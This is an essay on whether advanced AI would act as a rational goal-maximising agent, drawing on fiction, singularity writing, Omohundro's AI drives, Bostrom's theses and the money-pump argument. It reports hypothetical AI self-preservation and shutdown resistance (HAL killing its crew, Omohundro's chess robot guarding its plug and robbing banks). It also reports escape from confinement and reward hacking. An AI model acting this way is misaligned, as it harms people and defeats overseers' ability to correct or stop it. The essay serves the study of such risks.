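# Would advanced AI be rational? The rational machine of fiction and singularity writing, real AI systems, and the view that rationality is socially constructed

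## The rational machine in fiction and in singularity writing

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on information about its surroundings, such as a person, a company or a chess program. Economists and computer scientists call an agent rational if it picks the actions that best serve its goals, given what it knows. Much science fiction pictures advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a rational agent, as does most writing about the technological singularity, a hypothetical time when machines more intelligent than people take over the work of making further progress. This imagined machine has a fixed goal and consistent preferences, and it calculates which action will achieve the goal.

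Forecasts of how AI will fail depend on whether real systems resemble the rational machine of fiction and singularity writing. A very capable machine with a fixed goal fails by competently pursuing the wrong one, so its makers have to get the goal right beforehand or keep the power to change it. Without a steady goal, a machine fails more like a badly run factory, through mistakes that vary from day to day, and testing and supervision help more than wording the goal carefully.

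People also disagree about what "rational" means, which is a separate question from how advanced AI would behave. Decision theorists generally treat rationality as a standard for any mind, human or not, while social constructivists about rationality hold that standards of good reasoning depend on communities. Answering one question would not answer the other. A machine might pursue one goal with perfect steadiness even if no universal standard made that the right way to act, and such a standard might exist without any machine ever meeting it.

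### HAL, Cutie and Speedy

HAL 9000 is the computer that runs the spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and in the novel Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside it. The ship has a crew of five, three of them in hibernation. HAL reports a fault in an antenna part, but the two waking astronauts find nothing wrong with it. They go where HAL can't hear them to discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips. It kills one of them outside the ship, shuts off life support for the crew in hibernation, and refuses to let the other astronaut back in.

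From the outside, this looks like cold calculation. Clarke's novel gives a messier account. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 2020), a philosopher's essay first published in the 1990s, examines that account as a defence lawyer might. HAL had orders to hide the mission's purpose from the crew, and Clarke describes a conflict "between truth, and concealment of truth" that slowly ruins the computer. HAL starts to make mistakes and, like a neurotic, would have denied making them. The 1984 sequel film keeps this explanation. *2001: A Space Odyssey (1968)*, a page in an online project on computers in cinema, recounts that in the sequel HAL's creator blames officials who ordered it to lie when it did not know how.

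Dennett thinks the weakest point in Clarke's story is the boast that HAL's series is "foolproof and incapable of error", because HAL is supposed to be a heuristic computer, which works by rules of thumb. A chess program cannot examine every possible line of play, so it cuts its search short and risks missing something. A program that has to cope with the open world must take far more such risks. Alan Turing said in the 1940s that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent.

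Dennett also leaves HAL's motive open, and the killings are consistent with either of two motives. HAL may have dreaded disconnection, which Clarke calls an "unimaginable state of unconsciousness". In that case, survival was one of HAL's final goals, something it wanted for its own sake. Or HAL may have believed that the mission would fail without it, which would make survival an instrumental goal, wanted because it helped HAL complete the mission.

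Isaac Asimov had written about stranger robots a generation earlier. In "Reason" (1941), two engineers, Powell and Donovan, assemble a robot, QT-1 or "Cutie", to run a space station that beams solar energy to Earth. Cutie refuses to believe that they made it. Like Descartes, it starts from the certainty that it exists because it thinks. It then assumes that no being can create another superior to itself, observes that the engineers are weak and need sleep, and concludes that its maker must be the station's energy converter, which it calls the Master. When the engineers build another robot in front of it, Cutie replies that they only put together parts the Master had made. Later, an electron storm threatens to push the energy beam off target and burn part of the Earth. Cutie does not believe the Earth exists, but it holds the beam steadier than the engineers could have because it thinks the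 Master wants the dials to stay level.

UNC Charlotte's course page *Rationalism vs. Empiricism* presents Cutie as a rationalist in the philosophical sense, someone who deduces conclusions from premises taken as self-evident, and the engineers as empiricists, who rely on observation. Although Cutie's deductions are valid and its picture of the world is false, the station has never run better.

Asimov first spelled out his Three Laws of Robotics in "Runaround" (1942). A robot must not harm a human being or let one come to harm; it must obey orders, unless that breaks the First Law; and it must protect its own existence, unless that breaks either of the others. On Mercury, Donovan casually tells a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. Something near the pool endangers the robot, and because Speedy is an expensive model, its makers have strengthened its Third Law. The order pushes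 Speedy toward the pool, but the danger pushes it back more strongly as it gets closer, so it runs in circles at the distance where the two pushes are equal. Powell ends the deadlock by walking out into the lethal heat, so that the First Law outweighs the other two. A rational agent in the economists' sense would have compared selenium with some risk of damage against safety without selenium, and then either fetched the selenium or stayed away. Speedy has no such ranking of outcomes and just responds to the forces acting on it at each moment.

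Fiction is mixed on whether machines are rational. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear: immortality and inhumanity, ease and obsolescence, gratification and alienation, and dominance and uprising. These categories cover what people want or dread from machines, not how the machines reason, so the claim that fiction favours the rational machine still rests on famous examples.

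Some of those examples show nearly the reverse of a machine with a fixed goal. In *Life, but not as we know it*, the media scholar Goode (2018) found a common plot in *2001*, the *Terminator* films and *The Matrix*: a machine becomes conscious, rebels and outgrows the function its makers gave it. Skynet, the military system in *The Terminator*, does at least fight for its own survival, and Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*, escapes by using a man whom she then leaves to die. But Samantha, the AI companion in *Her*, has desires that keep growing until her owner can no longer satisfy them. Writers also tend to skip the part of the story that would explain what a machine wants. An older, sceptical essay in Popular Science, *The End Is A.I*, gives examples: Skynet simply "got smart", and in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* two defence computers exchange data off screen and emerge minutes later as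 one mind.

### What the singularity writers wrote

Ideas pass between these stories and non-fiction in both directions. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile overview of speculation about AI, lists Clarke and Asimov among the novelists who inspired generations of engineers. Grba also warns that drama made for popular consumption is a poor basis for forecasts. Language models now train on such stories too, which may affect how they behave. However, the founding texts of singularity writing vary more than their reputation suggests, and the calculating agent appears only in the later ones.

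*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is the earliest of these singularity writings. I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction.

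Good also stated the principle on which the later picture rests. He called it the "principle of rationality": the recommendation to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an action, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

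Suppose a program has to route a delivery van. The short route crosses a bridge that is open with probability 0.7. The parcel arrives early if the bridge is open, which has a utility of 10, and too late to be useful if it is closed, which has a utility of 0. The ring road always gets the parcel there on time, which has a utility of 6. The bridge has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the program should choose the bridge. If a traffic report lowers the probability that the bridge is open to 0.5, its expected utility drops to 5, and the program should choose the ring road.

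Good added that the agent must also account for the time and effort of handling information, including thinking. In the van example, a program that could find out for certain whether the bridge was open before choosing would take the bridge seven times in ten and the ring road otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. That is 1.8 more than the 7 it would expect without checking. If checking would itself lower utility by more than 1.8, the rational program does not check.

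Good offered all this as an account of how a rational person should draw conclusions. He did not infer from it that the ultraintelligent machine would have a fixed goal. He expected a huge artificial neural network that would learn by positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child learns from a teacher. It would need great skill in ordinary language, and Good thought natural language, or something like it, might be more essential to scientific imagination than formal logic. This machine is much closer to a present-day language model than to HAL. A language model is an AI system trained to predict text and then usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

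The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the singularity its familiar form. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described it as a point where "our models must be discarded". Read literally, that includes the model of the rational agent. Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind like ours running much faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind that differs from ours as ours does from a dog's, and complained that most speculation dealt only with the weak kind. His own argument against confining a superintelligence also deals only with the weak kind. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their houses by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within a few years of their own time, he wrote, they would find some "helpful advice" that would also set them free. Vinge assumes that the prisoner wants to get out, but that wish comes from the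 human reader. He thought rules such as Asimov's Laws were no better a safeguard, since rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals.

The calculating agent appears in full in the essays of Luke Muehlhauser, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the early 2010s. In *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality* (2011), he called his understanding of rationality the main reason he took the problems of superintelligence seriously. He distinguished epistemic rationality, which is forming beliefs that fit the evidence, from instrumental rationality, which is choosing the means that best serve one's goals, whatever they are. Logic and probability theory govern the first, and decision theory governs the second. In the van example, epistemic rationality sets the 0.7 and instrumental rationality guides the choice of action. Muehlhauser compared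 these norms to laws that anyone is free to break, though doing so leads to fewer true beliefs or less success. He could apply them to machines because they don't refer to human beings. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm then pictured a future AI so powerful that people could not stop it from achieving its goals. Unlike existing systems that learned from a reward signal, it would have a utility function over states of the world.

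Muehlhauser's laws are about how an agent should choose, and people, who are intelligent, break them all the time. Predicting that an advanced machine will obey them therefore requires a further argument, like those Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made.

### From game theory to the textbook

The mathematics behind this picture predates it. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out a few conditions on an agent's preferences between gambles. They proved that if the preferences meet these conditions, one can assign utilities to the outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Such an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, but it need not calculate anything or know what utility is.

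Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig brought this idea into the standard textbook of AI, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which presents the field as the study and construction of rational agents. They define a rational agent as one that selects the action it can expect to score highest on a performance measure, given what it has perceived so far and its built-in knowledge. This definition requires less than later popular versions in two ways. A rational agent can be wrong, because it only has to act well on the evidence it has. A program can also count as rational without wanting anything, because the performance measure belongs to whoever judges it. Engineers used the definition to compare designs, and it would need separate support as a forecast of what sufficiently clever machines will become.

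*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), by Paul Erickson, Judy Klein, Lorraine Daston and colleagues, traces the idea of rationality as rule-following to American social science after 1945. Much of that work was funded by the military and done at places such as the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked on nuclear strategy. The book contrasts an older notion of reason, which included judgement about when a rule does not apply, with a newer notion of rationality as following explicit rules that a machine could in principle follow too. Such rules were attractive for nuclear crises because they did not depend on a frightened person's judgement. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, dissented from within the same circles, arguing that real people and organisations cannot compute the best option and settle for one that is good enough.

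James O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) that RAND nurtured the idea of intelligence "as pure calculation, divorced from culture or politics", and that this idea reached the superintelligence debate through Turing, von Neumann and Good. The link is plausible for the mathematics, but it fits Good's essay poorly, since the essay describes the machine as a childlike pupil and discusses language and meaning. O'Sullivan also grants that the abstract reasoning he criticises clarified questions of control and long-term risk.

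### Five properties under one word

The word "rational" in these texts covers at least five different properties, and a machine could have some of them without the others.

- Coherent preferences: preferences that one can represent as maximising the expected value of a single utility function. Speedy lacks them.
- Task persistence: keeping to one task over many steps until it is done. Cutie has it in abundance. A system could choose consistently between any two options put to it and still wander off a long job halfway through.
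- Self-preservation: acting to avoid shutdown or alteration. Nothing in von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions requires this. An agent that ranked being switched off above every other outcome could satisfy them perfectly.
- Accurate belief. Cutie shows how far this can come apart from competence at a task, at least where the false beliefs happen to recommend the right actions.
- An unemotional, calculating manner, as in HAL's level voice or in Mr Spock, the *Star Trek* officer who prizes logic.

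Audiences probably recognise the rational machine of fiction by its manner, but singularity writers reject manner as a mark of rationality. In *Why Spock is Not Rational*, Muehlhauser draws on a talk by Julia Galef to describe scenes in which Spock reasons badly. In one, Spock expects hostile aliens to flee after a show of superior weapons, but they attack in anger. He had plenty of evidence that they were emotional, so his prediction was a failure of epistemic rationality. In another, he declines to analyse a danger because he has insufficient information, without considering whether more information is worth waiting for. Muehlhauser adds that emotions also give people many of their goals and sometimes help in reaching them.

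Dennett reaches a similar view by considering how a machine would need to be designed. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996, took a stray pawn while its king was under attack, and a grandmaster said that the machine had no fear. The move worked because chess is a small world and Deep Blue was very fast. Dennett argues that in the wider world a machine would benefit from states that function like emotions, shifting its attention and setting its priorities in time to act. He cites Antonio Damasio's work with brain-damaged patients who make very poor decisions because they lack emotional responses. A machine that sounds anxious or warm might therefore choose more coherently than one that sounds like HAL.

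### Three claims about social construction

"Rationality is socially constructed" can mean three things. The historical claim is that particular people with particular interests put the concept together. Erickson and colleagues make a detailed case for this, and few philosophers would deny it. The practice claim is that people learn from others how to reason, and reason well largely in company, through teaching, argument and criticism. The relativist claim is that no standard of good reasoning is valid beyond the community that holds it.

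*Artificial intelligence versus collective intelligence* (Halpin, 2025) combines the historical claim with the practice claim. Halpin argues that AI took the self-governing individual of Locke and Kant as its model of intelligence, and that Simon explicitly tied his work on AI to a programme in economics and politics. Halpin thinks this view of intelligence misdescribes large language models, which are statistical models of what a great many people wrote on the web, and he locates intelligence in people and machines working together. His argument is compatible with the view that a contradiction is a mistake everywhere.

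The historical claim does not imply the relativist one. Probability theory, for example, has parochial origins. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged letters about gambling problems that a French nobleman had raised. One problem of the time concerned a bet on throwing at least one double six in 24 throws of two dice. The chance of winning is 1 − (35/36)^24, or about 49.1 per cent, so anyone who keeps taking the bet at even stakes loses money in the long run, and at the same rate whether or not their community has heard of Pascal.

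A relativist can answer that the dice determine how often the gambler loses, but that further rules are needed to treat past throws as evidence about future ones and steady losses as a reason to stop. Nobody can defend such rules without relying on them at some point, and a community with different rules could defend its own in the same circular way. The universalist can reply that every standard, including the relativist's, is ultimately circular, and that this does not show that all standards are equally good. The relativist's argument is about how standards get their authority, so it does not depend on the concept of probability having a history.

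History is relevant to the forecasts. If strategists at RAND adopted the calculating agent as their model because it suited nuclear planning, and would have done so whatever minds are like, then its later popularity is no evidence that advanced machines will resemble it.

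## Omohundro's chess robot: does intelligence bring goal pursuit with it?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to agents whose preferences already meet certain conditions. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced machines would come to meet those conditions whatever their makers intended. His best-known example is a robot that plays chess.

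### What the robot does

Omohundro presented the paper at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The definition covers any goal and any design, from neural networks to theorem provers. A later version, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), gives the robot a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. Omohundro expects a sufficiently powerful robot of this kind to do the following:

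- It improves itself. A better search algorithm helps in every later game, so few actions are worth more. If its makers block access to its code, the robot looks for a way round, perhaps by building a second machine to do the computing it can't do itself.
- It works out exactly what its goal is. The makers may have left the goal implicit in some algorithm, where a careless modification could change it, so the robot writes it down as an explicit utility function.
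- It makes its preferences consistent, because inconsistent preferences waste resources.
- It protects the utility function. A robot that also valued checkers would play less chess, so it resists anyone who tries to add checkers.
- It resists shutdown, since a robot without power wins no games. If it believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it looks for a permanent way to stop the roboticist.
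- It gathers resources. Computing power improves its play and money buys chess books and tutors, so it breaks into computers and robs banks.

Resisting shutdown follows from an ordinary expected-utility calculation. Suppose the robot expects to win 5,000 games in the coming year if it stays on, and estimates a 10 per cent chance that someone will unplug it before it wins any. Ignoring the plug has an expected utility of 0.9 × 5,000 = 4,500. Suppose guarding the plug removes the danger but takes time in which the robot could have won 100 games. Guarding then has an expected utility of 4,900, so the robot guards the plug. It has no fear of death, and it has no concern for the roboticist because its makers did not include that concern in its utility function. If they had subtracted 1,000 for injuring a person, and guarding the plug meant injuring someone, guarding would have an expected utility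 of 3,900 and the robot would leave the plug alone.

The story has four premises:

- The robot has a goal about the world. Omohundro points out that if its utility were the number in an internal register of wins, it could stop playing and simply raise the number.
- It has a model of the world that includes plugs, banks and itself, and it can act on them.
- It chooses every action by the expected effect on its goal, far into the future.
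- It can change its own design, and it would use this ability to remove its own irrationality.

Actual chess programs do not meet the second premise. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post by the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. With more computing power, the program looks more moves ahead but never produces a plan about electricity. This is correct for chess programs, but the argument does not apply to systems that can write code and send messages, as AI agents already can.

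### Would the robot repair its own preferences?

The premise about removing irrationality matters most, because any real machine would start out imperfectly rational. Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes fuel driving in circles. Competitors in a market exploit such flaws, and natural selection removes them, but only where a rival is currently exploiting them. A self-improving machine would look for every weakness in itself and remove it, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Machines with different designs would therefore converge on the same rational behaviour. This conclusion relies on the argument that inconsistent preferences can be exploited, which has a large literature of its own.

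Even if that argument succeeds, it is unclear which preference the traveller should change. Reversing any one of the three would break the circle, but the choice would determine whether the traveller ends up liking Memphis, New York or Chicago best. The traveller has a reason to stop wasting fuel, but nothing in the traveller's own values favours one reversal over another. A machine that began with inconsistent preferences might become consistent, but its final goal would then depend partly on how it happened to resolve the inconsistencies.

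Repair also takes effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to spread Omohundro's conclusions, but in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) he denies that agents have a strong general reason to remove every inconsistency from their beliefs about probability. A clever bookmaker could take money from an agent with inconsistent beliefs, but an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by leaving the inconsistencies alone and saves the effort of fixing them.

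Omohundro also reached the same conclusion by a different argument. *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013), a post on his website Self-Aware Systems, argues that designers will want consistent systems for important tasks, such as deciding which of several incoming missiles to shoot down. This forecast about engineers and their customers is plausible for missile defence. Developers of language models, however, do not usually write down a utility function, so one has to test whether their models choose consistently.

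### Bostrom's two theses

*The Superintelligent Will* divides the argument into two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach or calculate decimals of pi. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not cover how easy they would be to build.

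According to the instrumental convergence thesis, certain instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. A modest final goal does not necessarily prevent this. A machine that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to check that it had made 32, as long as checking had no downside for it and it had nothing better to do.

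Bostrom is more careful about survival than many later summaries. A program that can copy itself need not preserve any particular copy, as long as something with the same goals carries on. AI agents gave up their own runs in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but that alone does not refute him. An agent might also deliberately change its goals, for instance to value keeping its promises, so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

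Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". To show what this leaves out, he borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this indifference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning, and so highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

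Part of the conclusion follows almost directly from this definition, because an agent that is better at means-ends reasoning will be better at noticing that survival and money are useful means. But the definition describes a skill, and having a skill doesn't mean using it all the time for one purpose. A travel agent can plan a perfect trip to Peru without wanting to go there. Similarly, a machine could answer any question about how to achieve a goal without pursuing any goal between questions. Bostrom himself remarks that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully instrumentally rational in every domain.

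Two claims are easy to confuse here. The first is that an ideally rational agent with a goal like the chess robot's would protect itself and gather resources. The second is that an intelligent system will be, or will become, an ideally rational agent. Bostrom's examples support the first claim quite well, but supporting the second requires either Omohundro's premise about self-repair or evidence from how people build machines.

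The philosopher David Thorstad finds a similar gap in the convergence thesis. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he separates the claim that certain things would help agents reach their goals from the claim that agents will pursue those things. For example, a fortune would help almost any gardener to garden, but very few gardeners rob banks to get one.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* objects more narrowly to the idea that rational agents protect their goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. This argument works if being rational only means taking the necessary means to one's current goals. But the chess robot meets a stricter standard, because it compares all its actions by how many wins they lead to, and giving up chess leads to very few.

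### Wanting, defined by behaviour

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute define "wanting" by behaviour, which avoids the common objection that machines don't want anything. According to *Resources for Chapter 3*, a page on the book's website, an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers the world towards that outcome, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change, whether or not it feels anything. They expect AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things to want things in this sense, because impressive work involves getting past obstacles.

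Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about the book, grants that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but questions the earlier assumption that we should reason about AI as though it had preferences. On the behavioural definition, whether we should depends on the system and the setting. A strong chess program wants to win, in the sense that it finds a way past nearly every defence its opponent tries, but it doesn't want to stay plugged in, because it does nothing to prevent being unplugged. Wanting can therefore be narrow. It can also be brief. In the discussion under *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, an earlier post by Soares, one participant accepted that capable systems would want things but doubted that they needed to want anything over the long run, which is what matters most for danger.

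The definition makes the forecast testable. If an AI agent keeps at a task for weeks and works around whatever gets in its way, it wants the result, even if it has no feelings. An agent that drifts off the task, or pursues different outcomes each time someone runs it, does not want the result very much. Success at one hard task shows that a system steers towards that task's end, but showing that it steers towards the same thing across tasks takes further evidence.

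### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) think the case for danger rests on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". They reconstruct the case from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both, but in different senses of "intelligence". A machine would need general intelligence, like ours but greater, to escape human control, whereas intelligence is independent of goals only in the sense they call instrumental, which is Bostrom's sense.

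Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to notice when the problem itself has changed, and may give up a battle to win the war. Omohundro's robot needs the general's ability, since it thinks about things outside the game, such as plugs and banks. Müller and Cannon ask why its thinking would stop there. They imagine a superintelligent Go program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but supposedly can't think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". If it can work out what is relevant to its goal, they see no reason why it could not reflect on whether the goal is any good.

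In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that it could, because considering a thought is different from concluding that it is true. A superintelligent Go player can consider everything that people can, but it won't conclude that something matters more than Go, because by its own measure nothing does. Greater intelligence likewise makes a mind less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. To revise its goal, the machine would need a way to judge which goal is better, and it can judge only by its present goal. It would switch goals in strange circumstances. For example, a paperclip maximiser would take up conservation if a stronger machine promised it a mountain of paperclips for doing so and threatened to smash it otherwise.

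Häggström admits that this reply is a little circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. He also admits that it would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and act on. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, is less worried about that possibility, because a machine could write excellent ethics papers without caring about ethics. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without some motivation to do it. On their view, the machine would not be making sincere moral judgements, but it would still turn people into paperclips.

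Dung adds evidence from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding it for results. They can train systems to excel at almost any reward function, including pointless ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points without playing the game. Dung leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to train a system that handles a wide range of complicated real-world tasks. If only some rewards can produce such a system, its abilities would limit which goals it could have.

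These replies answer the charge of ambiguity. A single sense of intelligence, broad skill at finding means, is enough for both premises if the machine also has a final goal that governs everything it does. But human beings, the only general intelligences Müller and Cannon could point to in 2021, revise their goals. Häggström attributes this to confusion about what their final goals are, if they have any. If he is right, general intelligence does not require a clear and fixed final goal, and we would need another reason to expect one in a machine.

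### Would an agent with random goals seek power?

If a machine is ideally rational and nobody knows what it wants, the convergence thesis becomes a mathematical question about what a rational agent with randomly chosen goals would tend to do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that such an agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom thought. Gallow does not find the same support for power-seeking in general, and warns that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. For example, if power means being able to get what you want without giving anything up, everyone has a reason to want it.

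Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power without reference to the agent's own goals. In any situation, an agent's later choices can bring about certain gambles over final outcomes. One situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same gambles and some extra ones. Tarsney then proves that an expected utility maximiser with random utilities, where no outcome is favoured in advance, is more likely to choose the situation with more power.

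For example, suppose one door leads to outcome A, and another leads to a free choice between A and B. Ignoring ties, half of all random agents prefer B, and they take the door with the choice. The other half prefer A and can get it through either door, so they pick a door at random. Three quarters of the agents therefore take the door with the choice. Tarsney also proves the stronger result that an agent that cares about outcomes at all is virtually certain to choose a situation that widens its options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, and will accept some risk to get there.

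This applies to unplugging the robot. Once unplugged, the robot has only one gamble left, which is whatever happens without it. If it stays on, it could get roughly the same gamble by doing nothing, so staying on gives it at least as many options.

In most real choices, however, each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that in such cases no measure of power can always predict which option a random agent will tend to prefer. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. Option one lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other two equally likely. Option two lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each. An agent that is easy to please, with utilities of 1, 1 and 0, prefers option one, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 4/5. One that is hard to please, with utilities of 1, 0 and 0,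 prefers option two, which gives it 3/5 rather than 1/2, so predicting the choice requires knowing something about what the agent wants.

Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, because being able to bring about nearly any outcome is attractive whatever their goals. It is less informative about a world with many strong rivals, where grabbing power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life.

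All of this concerns ideal agents. Tarsney assumes agents that maximise expected utility, and is sceptical of the argument that training or competition would produce such agents. He also does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals. If a developer managed to give a system a strong dislike of taking power, the model would fit that system poorly.

### One goal or many values

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, rejects the ideal agent as a model of intelligence. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that an agent in the real world cannot work out the consequences of everything it might do. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves a turn and 60 turns, there are 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. Living things cope because evolution gave them many separate preferences, such as a dislike of bitter tastes, and each directs attention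 to something likely to matter. The preferences often conflict, which keeps any one of them from going to extremes.

Heylighen thinks language models picked up a similar mixture of values from human writing. A model asked to design a paperclip factory generates plausible next steps, which don't include using human flesh as raw material. A machine with a single overriding goal would lose this sense of relevance, so it would have to consider every obstacle to making paperclips, from termites to sunspots, and would never finish.

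The argument is convincing against a machine that calculates everything, but a machine can pursue one goal without doing that. Chess programs, whose only aim is to win, cut their search short, as Dennett pointed out, and they still beat every human player. Heylighen replies that such shortcuts usually work for only one sort of problem. But a model that had learned from human writing what is relevant to thousands of problems could apply that knowledge to a single goal, and training that rewards results might push it towards such a goal. Heylighen himself warns that pressure to maximise a single measure can lead to reward hacking, getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

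Even if Heylighen is right that intelligent machines will have many conflicting values, some of Omohundro's predictions could still come true. People also have many conflicting values and nothing like a consistent utility function, yet nearly all of them try to stay alive, and most would like more money. Machines that are far from ideally rational might likewise protect themselves and gather resources, though less single-mindedly than the chess robot.

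## The money pump argument for coherent preferences

Omohundro illustrates circular preferences with a traveller who wastes fuel driving in circles between three cities. Decision theorists usually add a trader who notices that someone's preferences are circular and charges them each time they go round the circle. They call the victim a money pump. Omohundro's premise that a capable machine would remove its own inconsistencies depends largely on this argument.

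### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay $1 to swap any of them for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A plus $1, and the agent accepts because it prefers C. The trader then offers B for C on the same terms, and finally A for B. After three swaps, the agent has A again but is $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

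An agent that knows all three offers in advance can escape. It foresees that it would take A at the last step, so giving up C for B really means giving up C for A, which it doesn't want. It stops after the first swap. However, the trader can set a different trap for an agent with foresight:

1. The agent may buy A for 1 and go home.
2. If it declines, it may take B for free and go home.
3. If it declines again, it chooses between A and C, both free.

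The agent reasons backwards. At step 3 it would choose C over A, so at step 2 it would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At step 1 it is therefore choosing between B and paying 1 for A, so it buys A. It could have had A for nothing by declining twice. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) sets this stricter test, in which the agent must end up paying for something it could have had for free, despite knowing the whole decision problem beforehand.

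The agent in both traps follows a dominated strategy, meaning another available strategy is at least as good in every respect the agent cares about and better in at least one.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

An agent without circular preferences may still have only a ranking, such as A first, B second and C third. To maximise expected utility it also needs to weigh a chance of A against the certainty of B. Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore considered preferences between lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. They used four conditions, or axioms:

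- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. It either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y for the agent, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. The same holds for any other odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers a gamble between X and Z to Y when the chance of X is high enough, and prefers Y to the gamble when the chance of X is low enough. No outcome is so bad that the tiniest risk of it outweighs everything else.

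An agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. As Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, the utilities are unique except for the choice of scale. One can add a constant to all of them or multiply them all by a positive number, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

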